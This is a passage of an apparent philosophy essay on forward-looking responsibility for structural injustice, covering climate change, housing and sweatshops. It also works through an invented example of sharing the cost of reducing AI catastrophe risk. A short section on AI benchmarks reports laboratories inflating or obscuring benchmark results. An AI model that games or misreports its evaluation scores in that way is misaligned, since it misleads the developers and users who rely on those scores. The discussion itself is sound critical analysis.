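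Jamieson came to this view because it is hard to connect anyone's emissions with anyone's injuries. Suppose many people each put a tiny, invisible amount of something into a blender, and a man drinks the mixture. It would be hard for any of them to feel responsible for its chalky taste. The link between a Sunday drive and its effects is even more remote. The exhaust slightly disturbs the carbon cycle, which warms the planet and changes the weather, and that weather may or may not include the hail that dents a particular car. Jamieson doubts we could ever say that the drive caused the dent. Since he thinks the main purpose of calling people responsible is to change what they do, he proposes asking who could make a difference.

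Agents differ in how they can help. The United Nations climate convention can't impose limits on countries that refuse them, so it would be pointless to hold it responsible for cutting emissions. It can share information, host negotiations and help shift the costs of adaptation to the countries that did most to create them. States can cut emissions directly, and Jamieson judges them by how well they do it. When he wrote, Germany got 28% of its electricity from renewable sources, while Australia, which is sunnier, got less than half that share. But a state acting alone can't make others act, so they benefit from its cuts without sharing the costs. Cities and regions are in much the same position.

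Jamieson thinks individuals have almost no direct effect on emissions but can show that they would accept stricter rules. When customers choose to pay more for green energy, politicians find it easier to raise the price of dirty energy.

Jamieson complains that firms escaped serious attention for two decades. He cites Richard Heede's finding that 90 firms were responsible for 63% of all carbon and methane emissions between 1854 and 2010. All but five of them still exist, and more than half of their emissions date from after 1988. Many have paid for misinformation and lobbied for policies that favour fossil fuels. They have not used their power and market share to move the world away from carbon, and Jamieson concludes that most of them violate their responsibility most of the time. Bourban's *Mitigation Duties* also considers each type of agent in turn, and adds cities, the World Trade Organization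 and the largest fossil fuel producers to the individuals and states that philosophers usually discuss.

Jamieson's definition doesn't fit all the agents he applies it to. An individual cannot "significantly mitigate" climate change, and he admits that a single vote or letter feels as ineffective as a single car journey. The same must be true of a single cyclist's signal to the transport ministry. Goodin's idea would solve this problem by assigning the duty to the whole group of cyclists and voters, and each member would then have reason to help the group organise.

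The phrase "excessive cost" is also a problem, because a company that owns only coal mines could say that leaving the coal in the ground would cost it everything. Jamieson deliberately leaves open how much cost is too much, but his verdict on the firms depends on the answer. His case is stronger on misinformation, because a firm that stops paying for it loses only the advantage it hoped to gain.

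Jamieson concedes that the history of these firms may seem irrelevant to a forward-looking view. It is relevant as evidence of their ability to help, since firms that produced so much can reduce a great deal. But if two firms are equally powerful and only one has spent years misleading the public, both have the same intervention-responsibility. Jamieson can avoid this result only because he thinks we need several conceptions of responsibility, including a backward-looking one that can address the misleading firm's conduct.

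### Paying for the reckless

One general weakness of the capacity principle, which Page raised, is that it charges careful rich countries as much as careless ones. Hayward (2012), in *Climate Change and Ethics*, adds that it may reward the wrong conduct, because countries that grew rich through efficiency or frugality would subsidise polluters.

Caney responds by making the principle depend partly on how people's wealth arose. Imagine two people who each own £200,000. One inherited it from grandparents who made their money in ways that endangered the climate, while the other's money came about justly. Both can object to paying for the Remainder on the grounds that taxing wealth discourages people from creating it and restricts their freedom. Only the second can add that she is entitled to her money because it arose justly. She therefore has one more good reason to keep it, so we should ask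 less of her. Caney sees that the argument applies equally to fortunes from the slave trade or from land taken from indigenous peoples, and he revises the principle to require more of anyone whose wealth arose unjustly, though he does not say how much more.

The revision makes the principle fairer but does little for incentives, since people cannot change how their grandparents got rich. In Caney's scheme, the incentive to pollute less comes from the rule that polluters pay first. Hayward observes that writers on climate justice seldom recommend ability to pay as the sole or primary principle, and suggests that it suits cases where other principles fail.

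### Avoiding ability

If being able to help brings duties, people have a reason to avoid becoming able. A seaside town that is tired of emergency calls might sell its lifeboat. Someone who holds this view can condemn the sale, because the town could still rescue people without much sacrifice when it sold the boat. They would find it harder to condemn a neighbouring town that never bought a lifeboat, because nobody can tell whether that town wanted to avoid the calls or preferred to spend the money on a library.

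One can answer that ability includes the ability to acquire the means to help. Caney's scientists have reason to invent clean technology as well as to share what already exists. Without limits, though, this would give nearly everyone a duty to train as a nurse. It is more practical to require particular agents to acquire particular abilities, as the law requires ships to carry lifeboats. For the same reason, it would be natural to require an AI developer to employ people who can test its systems. But the shipowner and the developer have these duties because they create the risk, by taking passengers to sea or building the system, and the capacity principle cannot provide that reason.

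### Where the demands stop

Singer's principle, as Caney states it, requires people to give until their own loss exceeds the benefit to those they help. Caney thinks we can keep the duty but limit it to what isn't too demanding for those able to help. Jamieson's "excessive cost" limits the duty in the same way.

A limit of this kind has to apply to the total someone pays rather than to each harm separately. Suppose a woman earns $60,000 a year and could significantly improve each of 200 bad situations for $500. No single payment is excessive, but together they come to $100,000. In *Distributive Justice and Climate Change*, Caney argues that ability to pay cannot be a principle for climate change alone, because whatever justifies it also justifies applying it to other burdens. A rich country that already pays for a great deal of development elsewhere may therefore owe less for the climate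 than an equally rich country that does not.

Adding up the burdens makes the principle consistent, but it doesn't limit how much a person must give. The idea of ability doesn't set a limit either, since a person remains able to give until she has very little left. The limit has to come from a view about what people may keep for their own lives. Young's model avoids some of this problem by confining responsibility to participants, but McKeown's version doesn't.

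### Help on the helper's terms

The agents best able to remedy a harm are usually powerful, and they may do it in a way that suits them. Caney gives examples from climate policy. Governments promoted biofuels to reduce the use of oil, but critics have linked American corn ethanol to higher food prices, Brazilian sugar cane to abuses of workers' rights and Malaysian palm oil to land grabs. Some schemes pay households for the solar power they feed into the grid and recover the cost from all consumers, so poorer people who can't afford panels subsidise richer ones who can. Governments spent $548 billion on fossil fuel subsidies in 2013, partly to make energy affordable for the poor, but according to the International Energy Agency only 8% reached the poorest fifth of the population.

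Gunnemyr tries to exclude this danger from his examples. The scientists may use their invention only if the garment workers judge it beneficial. The researchers must consult the islanders, respect their sovereignty and invite experts on colonialism to oversee the work. These are good conditions, but they come from the islanders' right to decide what happens to them, not from the researchers' ability to help. That right limits what any helper may do.

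Help can also leave the helper's power intact. A brand that raises wages in its suppliers' factories out of kindness relieves the workers' deprivation, but it can lower those wages again next year, so the workers are still dominated in Young's sense. One remedy is to divide the work again, so that those who can pay do not also decide how the money is spent. For example, a brand could pay for safety inspections and let the workers' union choose the inspectors.

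## Whether responsibility can do without blame

People often fail to do what these views require. A brand that could raise wages keeps them low, and a homeowner who hears about Sandy's eviction does nothing. Young thinks we should urge such people to act but not blame them, because blame makes people defensive and divides those who have to cooperate. Her critics answer that if we can't blame anyone for neglecting a duty, it is hardly a duty.

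### Young's case against blame

One of Young's two reasons for keeping blame out of political responsibility is that blame doesn't fit Sandy's case, because nobody can trace her trouble to one lender or one buyer.

The other argument against blame is that it doesn't help. People accused of a wrong usually look for an excuse or for somebody else to accuse. Courts can use this, since accusation and defence help them find out who did what. But suppose a city needs several thousand cheap flats. The developer blames the zoning board, the board blames residents who object to tall buildings, and the residents blame investors. Each is partly right, but nobody can build the flats until they all agree. Young calls this "blame-switching", according to Guljar (2026), who defends her in *Reimagining Justice Beyond Blame*.

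Young also borrows from Nietzsche the idea of ressentiment, a sufferer's wish to find a guilty person and make him suffer as much in return. She thinks that for many harms no equivalent suffering exists, and that searching for it allows people to "wallow in the past".

She doesn't want to abolish blame. In her view, banks that refuse to lend in certain neighbourhoods and landlords who let their buildings decay deserve blame and punishment. An official who makes a disastrous decision without informing himself may deserve them too. But she objects to blaming people for a general shortage of cheap housing when thousands of them contribute to it by doing what is normal.

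Victims may lose something if no one is blamed. Guljar cites the writer Jean Améry, a torture survivor, who held that a victim who demands punishment mainly wants the wrongdoer to face what he did and so recognise her as someone who was wronged. Guljar thinks public inquiries and truth commissions can give this recognition even when there is no single culprit. An inquiry could tell Sandy that she suffered an injustice and explain how it came about. If Young is right about her case, there is no wrongdoer who could admit to wronging her. A tenant whose landlord lied about the lease was wronged by a particular person, but Young would let her blame him.

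### Putting off a duty for too long

Martha Nussbaum's objection, in her foreword to *Responsibility for Justice*, concerns people who fail to act on their responsibility. Suppose a homeowner has a responsibility to help change the housing market, which means she ought to do something about it. If the time for acting passes and she has done nothing, she has failed to do what she ought to have done. Nussbaum concludes that "she is guilty of not having shouldered her responsibility", and thinks this follows simply from the meaning of "ought".

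Young seems to resist this step. She writes in the book that one has the responsibility "always now", in relation to present events and their future consequences. The philosopher Nicholas Smyth rejects her model for other reasons, but defends its consistency by comparing responsibility in her sense to the word "tomorrow". "Tomorrow is Sunday" is true on Saturday and false on Sunday, without contradiction. In the same way, the homeowner might have a responsibility on Monday to speak at Tuesday's council meeting, and on Wednesday only a responsibility to do what can still be done.

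This shows that Young's idea is coherent, but a coherent idea can still be bad. We could define a kind of loan that lapses whenever the borrower misses the repayment date, but nobody would lend on those terms.

Young can accept Nussbaum's conclusion and lose very little, because people can be blamed for neglecting a duty even if they didn't acquire it by doing something wrong. A lifeguard isn't to blame when a swimmer gets cramp, but she is to blame if she then watches him drown. Similarly, a woman who buys a flat at 30 in the normal way has done nothing wrong, but on Young's view she acquires a duty because she now takes part in the market. If she has done nothing about it by 60, we can blame her for thirty years of neglect, though still not for Sandy's eviction.

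Blaming the woman for neglect also avoids the problem that led Young to give up the liability model, because nobody has to trace somebody else's homelessness to the purchase of the flat. We need to know only what she could reasonably have done and whether she did any of it.

The concession weakens Young's claim that blame doesn't help, since people accused of neglect can become defensive too. But they can also respond by starting to act, whereas someone accused of having bought the flat can't undo the purchase and can only offer an excuse.

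Nussbaum also understates how hard it is to say when neglect begins. Young lets people choose which injustices to work on and when, so missing one meeting doesn't show neglect. The homeowner may spend her weekends campaigning about garment factories. She is clearly at fault only if she does nothing about any injustice for years. A large clothing retailer has much less choice, because its power lies mostly in the clothing trade. If it has known for two years that its suppliers lock their fire exits and has done nothing, working on housing instead is no excuse. So the powerful would be blamed for neglect sooner than ordinary people, and they should be.

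### What happens to those who do nothing

Christian Barry and Luara Ferracioli (2013) make a similar complaint in *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, a review essay on the book. They argue that a purely forward-looking model does not hold people's past failures to act against them, and that this has three bad results.

The model's judgements don't fit together over time. On this model, people have weighty reasons to act now, but if they do nothing, that failure adds no weight to their reasons later.

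The clean slate is also unfair to those who behaved well. Suppose two countries could each spare $10 billion to improve working conditions. One manages its economy carefully, while the other wastes $8 billion on aircraft it doesn't need. If each must now contribute according to what it can spare, the careful country owes five times as much as the wasteful one. This objection applies at least as much to the capacity principle, and Page raised a similar one about rich countries with high and low emissions.

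Finally, if nobody is blamed for past inaction, people lose one reason to act. A company that can improve its suppliers' factories today might as well wait if nobody will hold the delay against it in twenty years. Barry and Ferracioli ask what Young would say to such a company after millions more people had suffered. Excusing the company would be an unwelcome conclusion, but they think that holding it responsible for the delay would bring her view much closer to the liability model.

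The two views would be closer but still distinct. The company would be liable for what it failed to do once it had a duty, and Young could still explain where the duty came from without finding fault. She could say that the company must do more now than it would have had to do twenty years ago, which answers all three complaints. She would have to give up only the claim that political responsibility never refers to the past.

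Guljar thinks Young need not concede even this. He says that Nussbaum, Barry and Ferracioli all judge her model by the standards of the liability model, which serves a different purpose. That would be a fair reply to a demand for a list of offences and penalties. But it is reasonable to ask what we should say to a person who ignores her duty, whatever the duty's source.

His own proposal is "transformative sanction", a penalty or order meant to change a structure rather than give wrongdoers what they deserve. His example is a 2013 federal court ruling on the New York police's practice of stopping and searching people in the street. The court ordered new training, new policies and an independent monitor, and didn't punish individual officers. This is a good example of a remedy that looks ahead. But the court chose this sensible remedy only after applying the liability model to the department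 and finding that the police had violated people's constitutional rights.

### Whether blame fits after all

Barry and Ferracioli also dispute Young's claim that the liability model can't apply to ordinary participants. They say she relies on a narrow test of causation, under which a person causes a harm only if it would not have happened, or would have been less severe, without them. Courts and legal theorists widely reject this test. If ten people push a rock onto a car when any five of them could have done it, the test implies that none of the ten caused the harm.

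A broader test counts an act as a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was enough to produce the harm. If a dangerous factory needs 100,000 orders to stay in business and gets 300,000, no single order keeps it open. But each order belongs to a group of exactly 100,000 that would have been enough to keep it open and would have fallen short without that order. On this test, each shopper is a cause of the danger.

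They also deny that holding one party liable clears the others. A factory owner's liability for a dangerous workshop doesn't excuse the companies that demand faster delivery at lower prices, if their demands help explain why he won't make it safer. Logically, this is a good point against Young. She could reply that people draw the inference anyway, and stop looking for others who are responsible once they have someone to blame.

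However, someone can contribute to a harm without being to blame for it. Barry and Ferracioli distinguish between what someone is liable to, such as blame, punishment or a share of the burden, and the grounds on which she is liable. They are mainly interested in who must bear burdens or make an effort, and they assign this duty to everyone who helps to sustain unjust rules, can find out about reforms that would help, and can act without great sacrifice. A shopper who meets these conditions owes an effort, but meeting them doesn't show that she has behaved badly. Young's view of her is very similar, especially once we add Gunnemyr's excuse for people who have no reasonable opportunity to act.

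Barry and Ferracioli think Sandy's situation is largely due to bad decisions by politicians and the people who supported them. Politicians choose how much to spend on social housing and whether investors may leave flats empty. Young treats those decisions as part of the background that thousands of people produce together.

### Injustice that somebody could end

McKeown's division of structural injustice into pure, avoidable and deliberate kinds helps with this dispute because it separates cases by whether powerful agents could change the structure and whether they keep it going for gain. Young treats homelessness as structural injustice without further distinction, but McKeown counts it as avoidable because rich states have the means to end it. She counts sweatshops as deliberate partly because clothing companies threaten to move production if a government raises the minimum wage.

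McKeown holds the powerful morally responsible in the avoidable and deliberate cases because the usual excuses don't apply to them. A shopper can say that she couldn't have changed anything by herself, and a subcontractor can say that he would otherwise have gone bankrupt. A government that could house everyone and a company that pays lobbyists to keep wages down can't make either excuse, since they know what is happening and choose to act or not to act.

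The two cases need different arguments, though. We can blame the lobbying company in the ordinary way for what it does. The company may say that it was only one member of a trade association and that its subscription made no difference. Guljar summarises the philosopher Christopher Kutz's answer, which is that people who intentionally join a common project share responsibility for the harm it does, however small their own part. This idea works badly for a housing market, which has no common project, but well for an association with a plan and a budget.

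A government that leaves people homeless is failing to act, and that is blameworthy only if it ought to have helped. McKeown therefore has to show that someone had a duty to help before she can blame them. A government's duty comes with its role, but a company's has to come from taking part in the injustice, gaining from it, or being able to help. Those are the grounds that forward-looking theories offer, so blame for an avoidable injustice depends on these theories and can't replace them.

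In *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), Branford and Kraft apply McKeown's categories to AI benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to score and rank their systems. High scores bring laboratories investment, citations and public trust, so researchers work on whatever raises scores on the popular tests. Branford and Kraft argue that this harms smaller laboratories, researchers who work on less widely used languages, and users whom the tests represent badly. In an earlier analysis of 20 question-answering tests, Kraft and two colleagues found several that over-represented questions about men and Western places.

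Branford and Kraft class benchmarking as an avoidable structural injustice, though they think it looks at first like a pure one because nobody designed the race for high scores and most researchers who take part mean well. They call it avoidable because the harms are now foreseeable, and because rich companies, which increasingly create the most popular tests, could change the system but go on benefiting from it. They give these companies a greater share of the responsibility without accusing every researcher of complicity.

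Some of their cases call for ordinary blame. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, has said that the company's results for its Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit". OpenAI and the organisation that built a mathematics benchmark kept quiet about OpenAI's funding of it until OpenAI announced a model that did well on it. As Young would expect, punishing such conduct would leave the race for scores unchanged.

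Their argument that the injustice is avoidable is weaker when applied to a single company. A laboratory that stopped publishing scores might lose customers to its rivals, so the large companies may be able to change the system only as a group. A researcher whose work attracts little notice is also harmed less than a mother who may lose her home. One can agree that benchmarks distort research and still doubt that every distortion is an injustice in Young's sense.

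### Guilt, compassion and pride

Smyth's main objection is that Young's model overlooks the role of emotions in moral life. He asks us to imagine telling some kind-hearted homeowners in Sandy's city about her and how people like them contribute to her trouble. We add that nobody is blaming them, and that they only have a responsibility to join others in changing things. Smyth expects them to feel guilty or ashamed anyway.

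Smyth takes his evidence from Young's own list of the ways people avoid responsibility. They say that the market leaves them no choice, that their own part makes no difference, that their families come first, or that the matter is somebody else's job. He thinks people make these excuses to fend off guilt, so they must already feel guilty. Telling them that this is criticism and not blame won't help, because the two feel the same to the person receiving them.

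Smyth asks what would move the homeowners to act if we did manage to prevent the guilt. Compassion could, but people who feel compassion for Sandy and do nothing will feel regret or guilt later. If someone never did, we would doubt that she had been compassionate. Anger at the housing system likewise turns into anger at oneself and at neighbours who do nothing. The model also seems to leave no room for pride. If the homeowners succeed and many families get decent flats, they should want to celebrate, and others should want to praise them. Campaigns depend on such feelings to keep people together. Smyth concludes that the model could work only for creatures very different from us.

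He is probably right that we can't talk to decent people about their part in an injustice without stirring up guilt, but it is less clear that Young has to prevent that guilt. A careful driver who hits a child may be miserable for years, and his friends can truthfully tell him that he isn't to blame without telling him to stop feeling miserable. Young's view is about what we may justifiably say of people, so she can allow them whatever feelings they have. She can also let them be proud of a successful campaign, though she would then have to let them be ashamed of never having joined one, which is no longer a problem once she has accepted Nussbaum's point about neglect.

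Smyth would talk about reasons instead of responsibility. If someone drops a child from a window, only that person is responsible for the danger, but a passer-by underneath has a powerful reason to catch the child. He suggests that homeowners may have reasons of integrity, which come from refusing to be part of an unjust system, however small their part. This describes many campaigners, but a person who mainly wants to avoid complicity may sell her shares or buy a different shirt and stop there, which Young thinks does little good. If the reasons come from people's feelings, those who feel nothing may have none. Smyth accepts that it is unclear who would have these reasons and how strong they would be.

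### What the psychology shows

Whether blame motivates people or puts them off is a factual question, and the philosophers offer little evidence on it. Young's lecture supports her claim that blame makes people defensive with two works of political theory. Guljar cites the psychologists June Tangney and Ronda Dearing for the view that guilt and shame often lead to denial, avoidance and blaming others. But Tangney and Dearing are best known for distinguishing the two emotions. They argue that people who feel ashamed of what they are tend to hide or lash out, while people who feel guilty about something they did are more inclined to apologise and make amends. This supports Young's worry about shame but is evidence against extending it to guilt.

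Smyth cites findings that compassionate or empathetic people report more guilt in general, and a 2017 study by Joana Duarte and José Pinto-Gouveia which found that nurses prone to guilt over their patients' suffering were especially vulnerable to burnout. Smyth uses this research to show that compassionate people can't avoid judging themselves. It also fits Young's view, since a campaign for cheaper housing may take twenty years and needs its most compassionate members not to burn out. But the study found only that guilt and burnout go together, so the guilt may have caused the burnout, or exhausted nurses may have come to feel guiltier.

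None of this research compares people who hear that they are to blame for a collective harm with people who hear that they share a responsibility to end it. A direct test would randomly assign homeowners to receive one message or the other, with a third group hearing only about the housing shortage. It would count how many came to a public meeting and how many were still attending a year later. It would also have to bring developers, officials and tenants together, because Young's claim is partly about whether people who have accused one another can still agree on a plan.

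Barry and Ferracioli argue that campaigners historically roused shoppers by blaming companies such as Nike. They add that severe poverty may get less attention than sweatshops because it is harder to find somebody to accuse. This is plausible, but other differences between the two causes could explain it. In any case, the people campaigners roused were mostly not the people they blamed. Shoppers may gladly join a protest against a brand while its managers respond as Young predicts, by saying that the factories belong to someone else.

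## How much each must do: one bill shared under four rules

People who accept a duty still need to know how much they must do, and most theories of responsibility don't specify an amount. An invented example makes it possible to compare the amounts these theories would imply.

Suppose that 100 units of money would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe to an acceptable level, and that four parties could pay. A is a leading AI developer. B is a small, reckless developer that releases powerful systems with hardly any testing. C makes the chips both developers use, and S is the state where all three companies operate. A has 90 units to spare, B has 15, C has 120 and S has 75. These numbers are made up, as are the shares of risk and benefit used for the table. The last column gives the amount left unpaid because B runs out of money.

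| Rule | A | B | C | S | Unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal share | 40 | 50 | 10 | 0 | 35 |
| Capacity | 30 | 5 | 40 | 25 | 0 |
| Benefit | 35 | 5 | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| Equal mix of the three | 35 | 20 | 33.3 | 11.7 | 5 |
| Mix with causation counted twice | 36.3 | 27.5 | 27.5 | 8.8 | 12.5 |

Under the causal rule, each party pays in proportion to the risk it adds, and B adds half of it. Under the capacity rule, each pays a third of its spare money. The benefit rule bases each party's share on what it gains from AI, which for S is tax revenue. The fourth rule averages the other three, and the last row shows a variant of it.

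If the parties share the bill by causal contribution, B owes 50 but can pay only 15. Once A and C have paid their shares, nobody has a duty under this rule to cover the missing 35, although A, C and S still have 235 units between them. Sharing by capacity funds the whole bill, but B pays only 5 despite creating half the danger.

Suppose B doubles the risk it creates while the others change nothing. The total risk rises from 100 to 150 and B's part of it from 50 to 100, so B's causal share rises to 66.7%. If the remedy still costs 100, B's bill rises from 50 to 66.7 under the causal rule but stays at 5 under the capacity rule. B has only 15 units, though, so it would pay no more than before, and the causal rule will deter it only if somebody charges or restricts it beforehand.

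The benefit rule is hardest on C, which pays half the bill but created only a tenth of the risk. The rule would deter B from creating extra risk only to the extent that the extra risk increased B's profit.

### The problem of weights

Even an equal average of the three grounds depends on how one lists them. C is rich partly because AI developers buy its chips, so including both capacity and benefit may count the same money twice. Someone who treats them as a single ground would give causation half the weight and each of the others a quarter, which raises B's bill from 20 to 27.5 and lowers C's from 33.3 to 27.5.

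More generally, if causation has weight *w* and the other two grounds split the rest equally, the bills are:

- A: 32.5 + 7.5*w*
- B: 5 + 45*w*
- C: 45 − 35*w*
- S: 17.5 − 17.5*w*

B will argue for a small *w* and C for a large one, while A has little at stake.

Miller leaves such disputes to intuition. In *Distributing States' Duties*, the philosopher Stephanie Collins thinks that the strength of each ground varies with the situation. If a mountaineer is badly hurt, the strongest member of the team should help him down, because he may need carrying. If the injury is slight, his closest friend may be the better choice, and if somebody caused the accident, perhaps that person should help. Collins also thinks that the burden of helping weakens some grounds more than others, so we may be able to demand more of someone at fault than of someone who is merely able to help. She accepts that precise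 weights will rarely be plausible and that people who disagree about them will have to compromise.

When the aim is to prevent a harm, there is good reason to give causation a lot of weight, because it is the only one of the three grounds that always responds when a party adds to the danger. But B's bill is 5 + 45*w*, where *w* is the weight on causation, and B can pay at most 15. If causation gets more than about 22% of the weight, part of the bill goes unpaid.

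### Topping up what B cannot pay

Collins has a way of dealing with the missing money. Her subject is how a state should pass on the costs of its duties to its citizens, but she begins with five teenage friends who earn pocket money by doing odd jobs. While they are carrying a bookcase downstairs, Tim is chatting and loses his footing, and the bookcase breaks a passing child's foot. At that moment everyone should lift as hard as they can, but different considerations apply to the medical bill. If Dawn, who took great care on the stairs, has to share the bill equally, she pays for Tim's negligence, and Tim has less reason to be careful next time.

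Collins concludes that a group should first divide the cost of its duty among the sources of that duty, according to their strength, and then divide each part among its members according to how far that source applies to them. For example, if a state's duty to cut emissions came equally from causation, capacity and benefit, it might raise a third of the money from people who buy petrol, a third from the wealthy and a third from oil and transport companies.

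The method runs short when the people to whom a source applies are dead or too poor to pay. Collins imagines that Australia owes its Aboriginal people $1 billion, and that the duty comes 50% from wrongdoing, 30% from the capacity to repair relations and 20% from benefit. If no living citizen did wrong, she drops that source and scales up the others in the same ratio, so that capacity accounts for 60% of the cost and benefit for 40%. If a few living wrongdoers could fairly bear 10%, they should pay that, and the other sources cover the remaining $900 million. (She divides this sum 67 to 33, which must be a slip, since a ratio of 30 to 20 still gives 60 to 40.)

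In the invented example, A pays its causal share of 40, C pays 10 and B pays the 15 it has. If A, C and S share the 35 that B can't pay according to capacity, A pays another 11.1, C another 14.7 and S 9.2. The final bills are about 51.1 for A, 15 for B, 24.7 for C and 9.2 for S. Sharing the 35 by benefit instead would raise C's bill to 28.4 and cut S's to 3.7.

Collins allows a top-up only if the remaining sources are strong enough to require it by themselves. One test is whether A, C and S would have to provide the 35 units if nobody had created the danger, as with an asteroid. If ability alone can oblige a party to give no more than a tenth of its spare money, the three owe at most 9, 12 and 7.5 units, and 6.5 remain unpaid. Collins would accept such a result, but she thinks that if it seems wrong to us, we should ask whether we have underrated one of the other sources.

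She applied her method to a state, which already has a duty and can tax its citizens to fulfil it. Extending it to A, B, C and S makes one difference, because these four separate parties are a group only if they make an agreement or S imposes one.

A has the strongest complaint. It pays 51.1, more than under any rule in the table, partly because a competitor was reckless. It would be fairer to treat the top-up as a loan, so that A, C and S could recover the 35 units from B's later profits. B would then have to plan on eventually paying its whole share if it survived.

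### Putting capacity first

In *Rethinking Remedial Responsibilities*, Brooks argues that Miller's procedure has an important flaw that earlier critics overlooked, and that a two-tiered version would fix it. He later describes the difficulty as one about the weight of each principle. In the invented example, weighing causation heavily would give B a job it cannot do.

Dzah, who puts capacity first, argues that when a state cannot repair an injustice it committed, the responsibility passes, as a matter of justice, to a group of states that can.

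Each party's share depends heavily on how strict the capacity test is. Suppose the rule excludes any party that can't pay its whole causal share. B can't pay 50, so it owes nothing. A and C then divide the bill in the ratio of their contributions, 4 to 1, and A pays 80 of its 90 units. This is a bad result, because the most reckless party is excused for being poor. It is much better to treat capacity as a limit on what each party pays. B then pays 15, and A and C divide the other 85 in the same ratio, so A pays 68 and C pays 17.

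A still pays 17 units more than it would under Collins's top-up, while S, which adds nothing to the risk, pays nothing. This seems unfair to A. A's contribution explains why it should pay for the risk it adds, but gives it no special connection to the risk B adds. If A must help cover B's debt, that is because it can afford to, and C and S can afford to as well.

### When C refuses

So far the only obstacle has been B's poverty. Suppose the four agree to share the bill by capacity, and C, which owes 40 and has 120, refuses to pay. This is a case of partial compliance, in which some of those who have a duty do not do their part. As Kugelberg and Stemplowska, in *Partial Compliance Theory*, describe the field, it concerns what morality requires of people once we take the noncompliance of others into account. The other three have three options:

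1. They can pay their own shares, which raises 60 units and leaves 40 unpaid.
2. They can take up the slack and pay C's share too. If they divide it by capacity, A's bill rises from 30 to 50, B's from 5 to 8.3 and S's from 25 to 41.7.
3. They can pay less, so as to match what the parties do on average.

Miller considers the same choice in his Tanner Lectures on climate change and thinks that in general each party should pay its own share, no more and no less. He has two arguments against matching the average. The first is that the average would keep falling. In the example it is 75%, because three parties pay in full and one pays nothing. If the three cut their payments to 75%, the average drops to about 56%, and if they match that, it drops to about 42%. The second is that a country that does less than a fair agreement requires harms the victims of climate change, whatever other countries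 do.

Miller argues against taking up the slack. He thinks it is unfair to make some parties do more than their share of a common task, and that a defaulter who sees others covering for it has a reason to do even less. In his view, the defaulter alone is responsible for the harm that results from the default. But he allows that if a disaster is close and only further cuts can prevent it, the consequences may outweigh fairness between the parties. Even then, he thinks, those who had done their share could not be criticised in the way the defaulters could.

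Those who believe in a duty to take up the slack reply that Miller is answering a question about how the contributors should treat one another, which is separate from what they owe the victims. If two children are drowning in a pond and two adults are beside it, each adult should save one child. If one adult walks away, the other must save both, even though his share was one. Similarly, C's refusal gives people threatened by an AI catastrophe no reason to give up their claim on A, as long as A can help without great sacrifice.

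The unfairness is real, but C may be responsible for it. According to *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, people who fail to contribute treat the contributors unfairly when two conditions hold. The failure must come from a blameworthy lack of response to moral reasons, such as the needs of drowning children or overburdened rescuers, and it must leave slack that the contributors have to take up. So A can have a duty to pay more and a justified complaint against C for putting it in that position.

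The worry about incentives is stronger, but the others can pay C's share now and still charge C later. S can also tax or fine C in the meantime. Miller was writing about states, which have no government over them. The perverse incentive he feared is less of a concern where one party can compel another. If C operated in a different country, S would lose most of this power and Miller's argument would be stronger.

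Miller's general rule also works better for some tasks than for others. If each unit of money removes the same amount of risk, 60 units do 60% of the good. If the money is for a single testing programme that cannot start until it has all 100, paying 60 achieves nothing, so the three must either find the other 40 or spend their money on something else.

Miller's claim that those who do their share cause no wrongful harm also fits the example poorly. A country that keeps within a fair emissions limit is limiting its own emissions. A has only paid its share into a fund, and if the fund falls short, A may still be building a system whose dangers nobody has dealt with. A should then slow down or spend more. S adds nothing to the risk, so it has more justification for relying on Miller's argument.

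Miller doesn't object to every conditional offer. A might announce that it will pay only if C does, or it might pay 10 units, wait for C to respond, and then pay more. Miller thinks such tactics can be justified if they are likely to bring C in, even though A would be wrong to withhold its share if they failed. A party may also insist on help that the agreement promised it. Miller thinks that China, when he was writing, could reasonably make its emission limits conditional on receiving technology and other assistance it needed to reduce poverty. He thinks the United States had no such justification for saying it would join only if China and India did.

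### Equal sacrifice

Miller's own principle for sharing the costs of climate change is an alternative to all four rules. It exempts countries where poverty is endemic, and even lets them emit more where they must do so to end poverty, provided they use the cleanest technology available. Other countries should cut emissions until each bears the same cost per head. Miller measures this cost by the economic growth a country would give up if it cut emissions in the cheapest way.

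Suppose two prosperous countries with equal populations must together cut 100 tonnes of emissions. One can cut a tonne for $10 and the other for $40. Under Miller's principle, the first cuts 80 tonnes and the second 20, so that each spends $800. Countries that have already invested in clean energy usually find further cuts expensive, so the principle burdens them less than a rule of equal percentage cuts would, and most of the cuts fall to heavy emitters that have done little. It would be cheaper for the first country to make all the cuts for $1,000 and for the two to split the bill, which would save each of them $300.

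Under Miller's rule, heavy emitters may still end up with larger emissions per head than other countries, which can look like a reward for past pollution. He answers that the aim is to reduce total emissions to a safe level, and that no particular distribution of emissions is valuable in itself. He admits that it will be hard to agree on what each country's cuts would have cost by the cheapest route. But governments already publish costed plans to persuade their own citizens, and they have no reason to exaggerate the costs in those plans.

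The more serious objection is that rich countries should sacrifice more. Miller replies that the sacrifices are modest. He cites the Stern report, which estimated that reducing emissions would cost about 1% of GDP and expected output in the richest economies to grow by more than 200% by 2050. He also cites research that finds little connection between average income and happiness once a country's income passes a certain level, so an equal cut should not hurt people in middle-income countries more than people in rich ones. But if extra income adds so little to happiness, the richest countries could also pay more without being noticeably less happy. His better argument is that the agreement needs the consent of countries that believe they earned their wealth, and they will resist paying extra for it.

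Equal cost per head makes no sense for A, B, C and S. If the three companies together employ 50,000 people and S has 50 million citizens, S would pay more than 99% of the bill. Charging each party the same amount fails too, because each would owe 25 and B has only 15. If the sacrifice is an equal fraction of what each party can spare, each pays a third of that amount, just as under the capacity rule. So equal sacrifice is a distinct rule only among parties of the same kind, such as prosperous states or, perhaps, leading AI developers of similar size.

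Miller's suggestions for taking recent history into account apply more easily to AI. One is to measure costs from an earlier date, such as 1990. A country whose emissions have risen since then must first undo the increase and then make its share of the cuts, while a country that has already cut its emissions gets credit for it. Under the same rule for AI, B would pay to undo any risk it has added since the chosen date before the parties share the remaining cost, and A would get credit for what it has spent on safety.

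### The scores

These rules all partly meet the first of the five tests, because they divide the whole bill among payers. None of them assigns the work, such as testing the systems or keeping track of the chips, though Miller's principle comes closest because it sets each country a target for its own emissions. The rules differ more on the other four tests.

| Rule | Can they pay? | Is it fair to them? | Does it deter? | Can we get the evidence? |
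|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal share | No, 35 short | Mostly | Yes, if the party has money to lose | Hardly |
| Capacity | Yes | Not to C and S | No | Yes |
| Benefit | Yes | Not to C | Only if risk brings profit | With difficulty |
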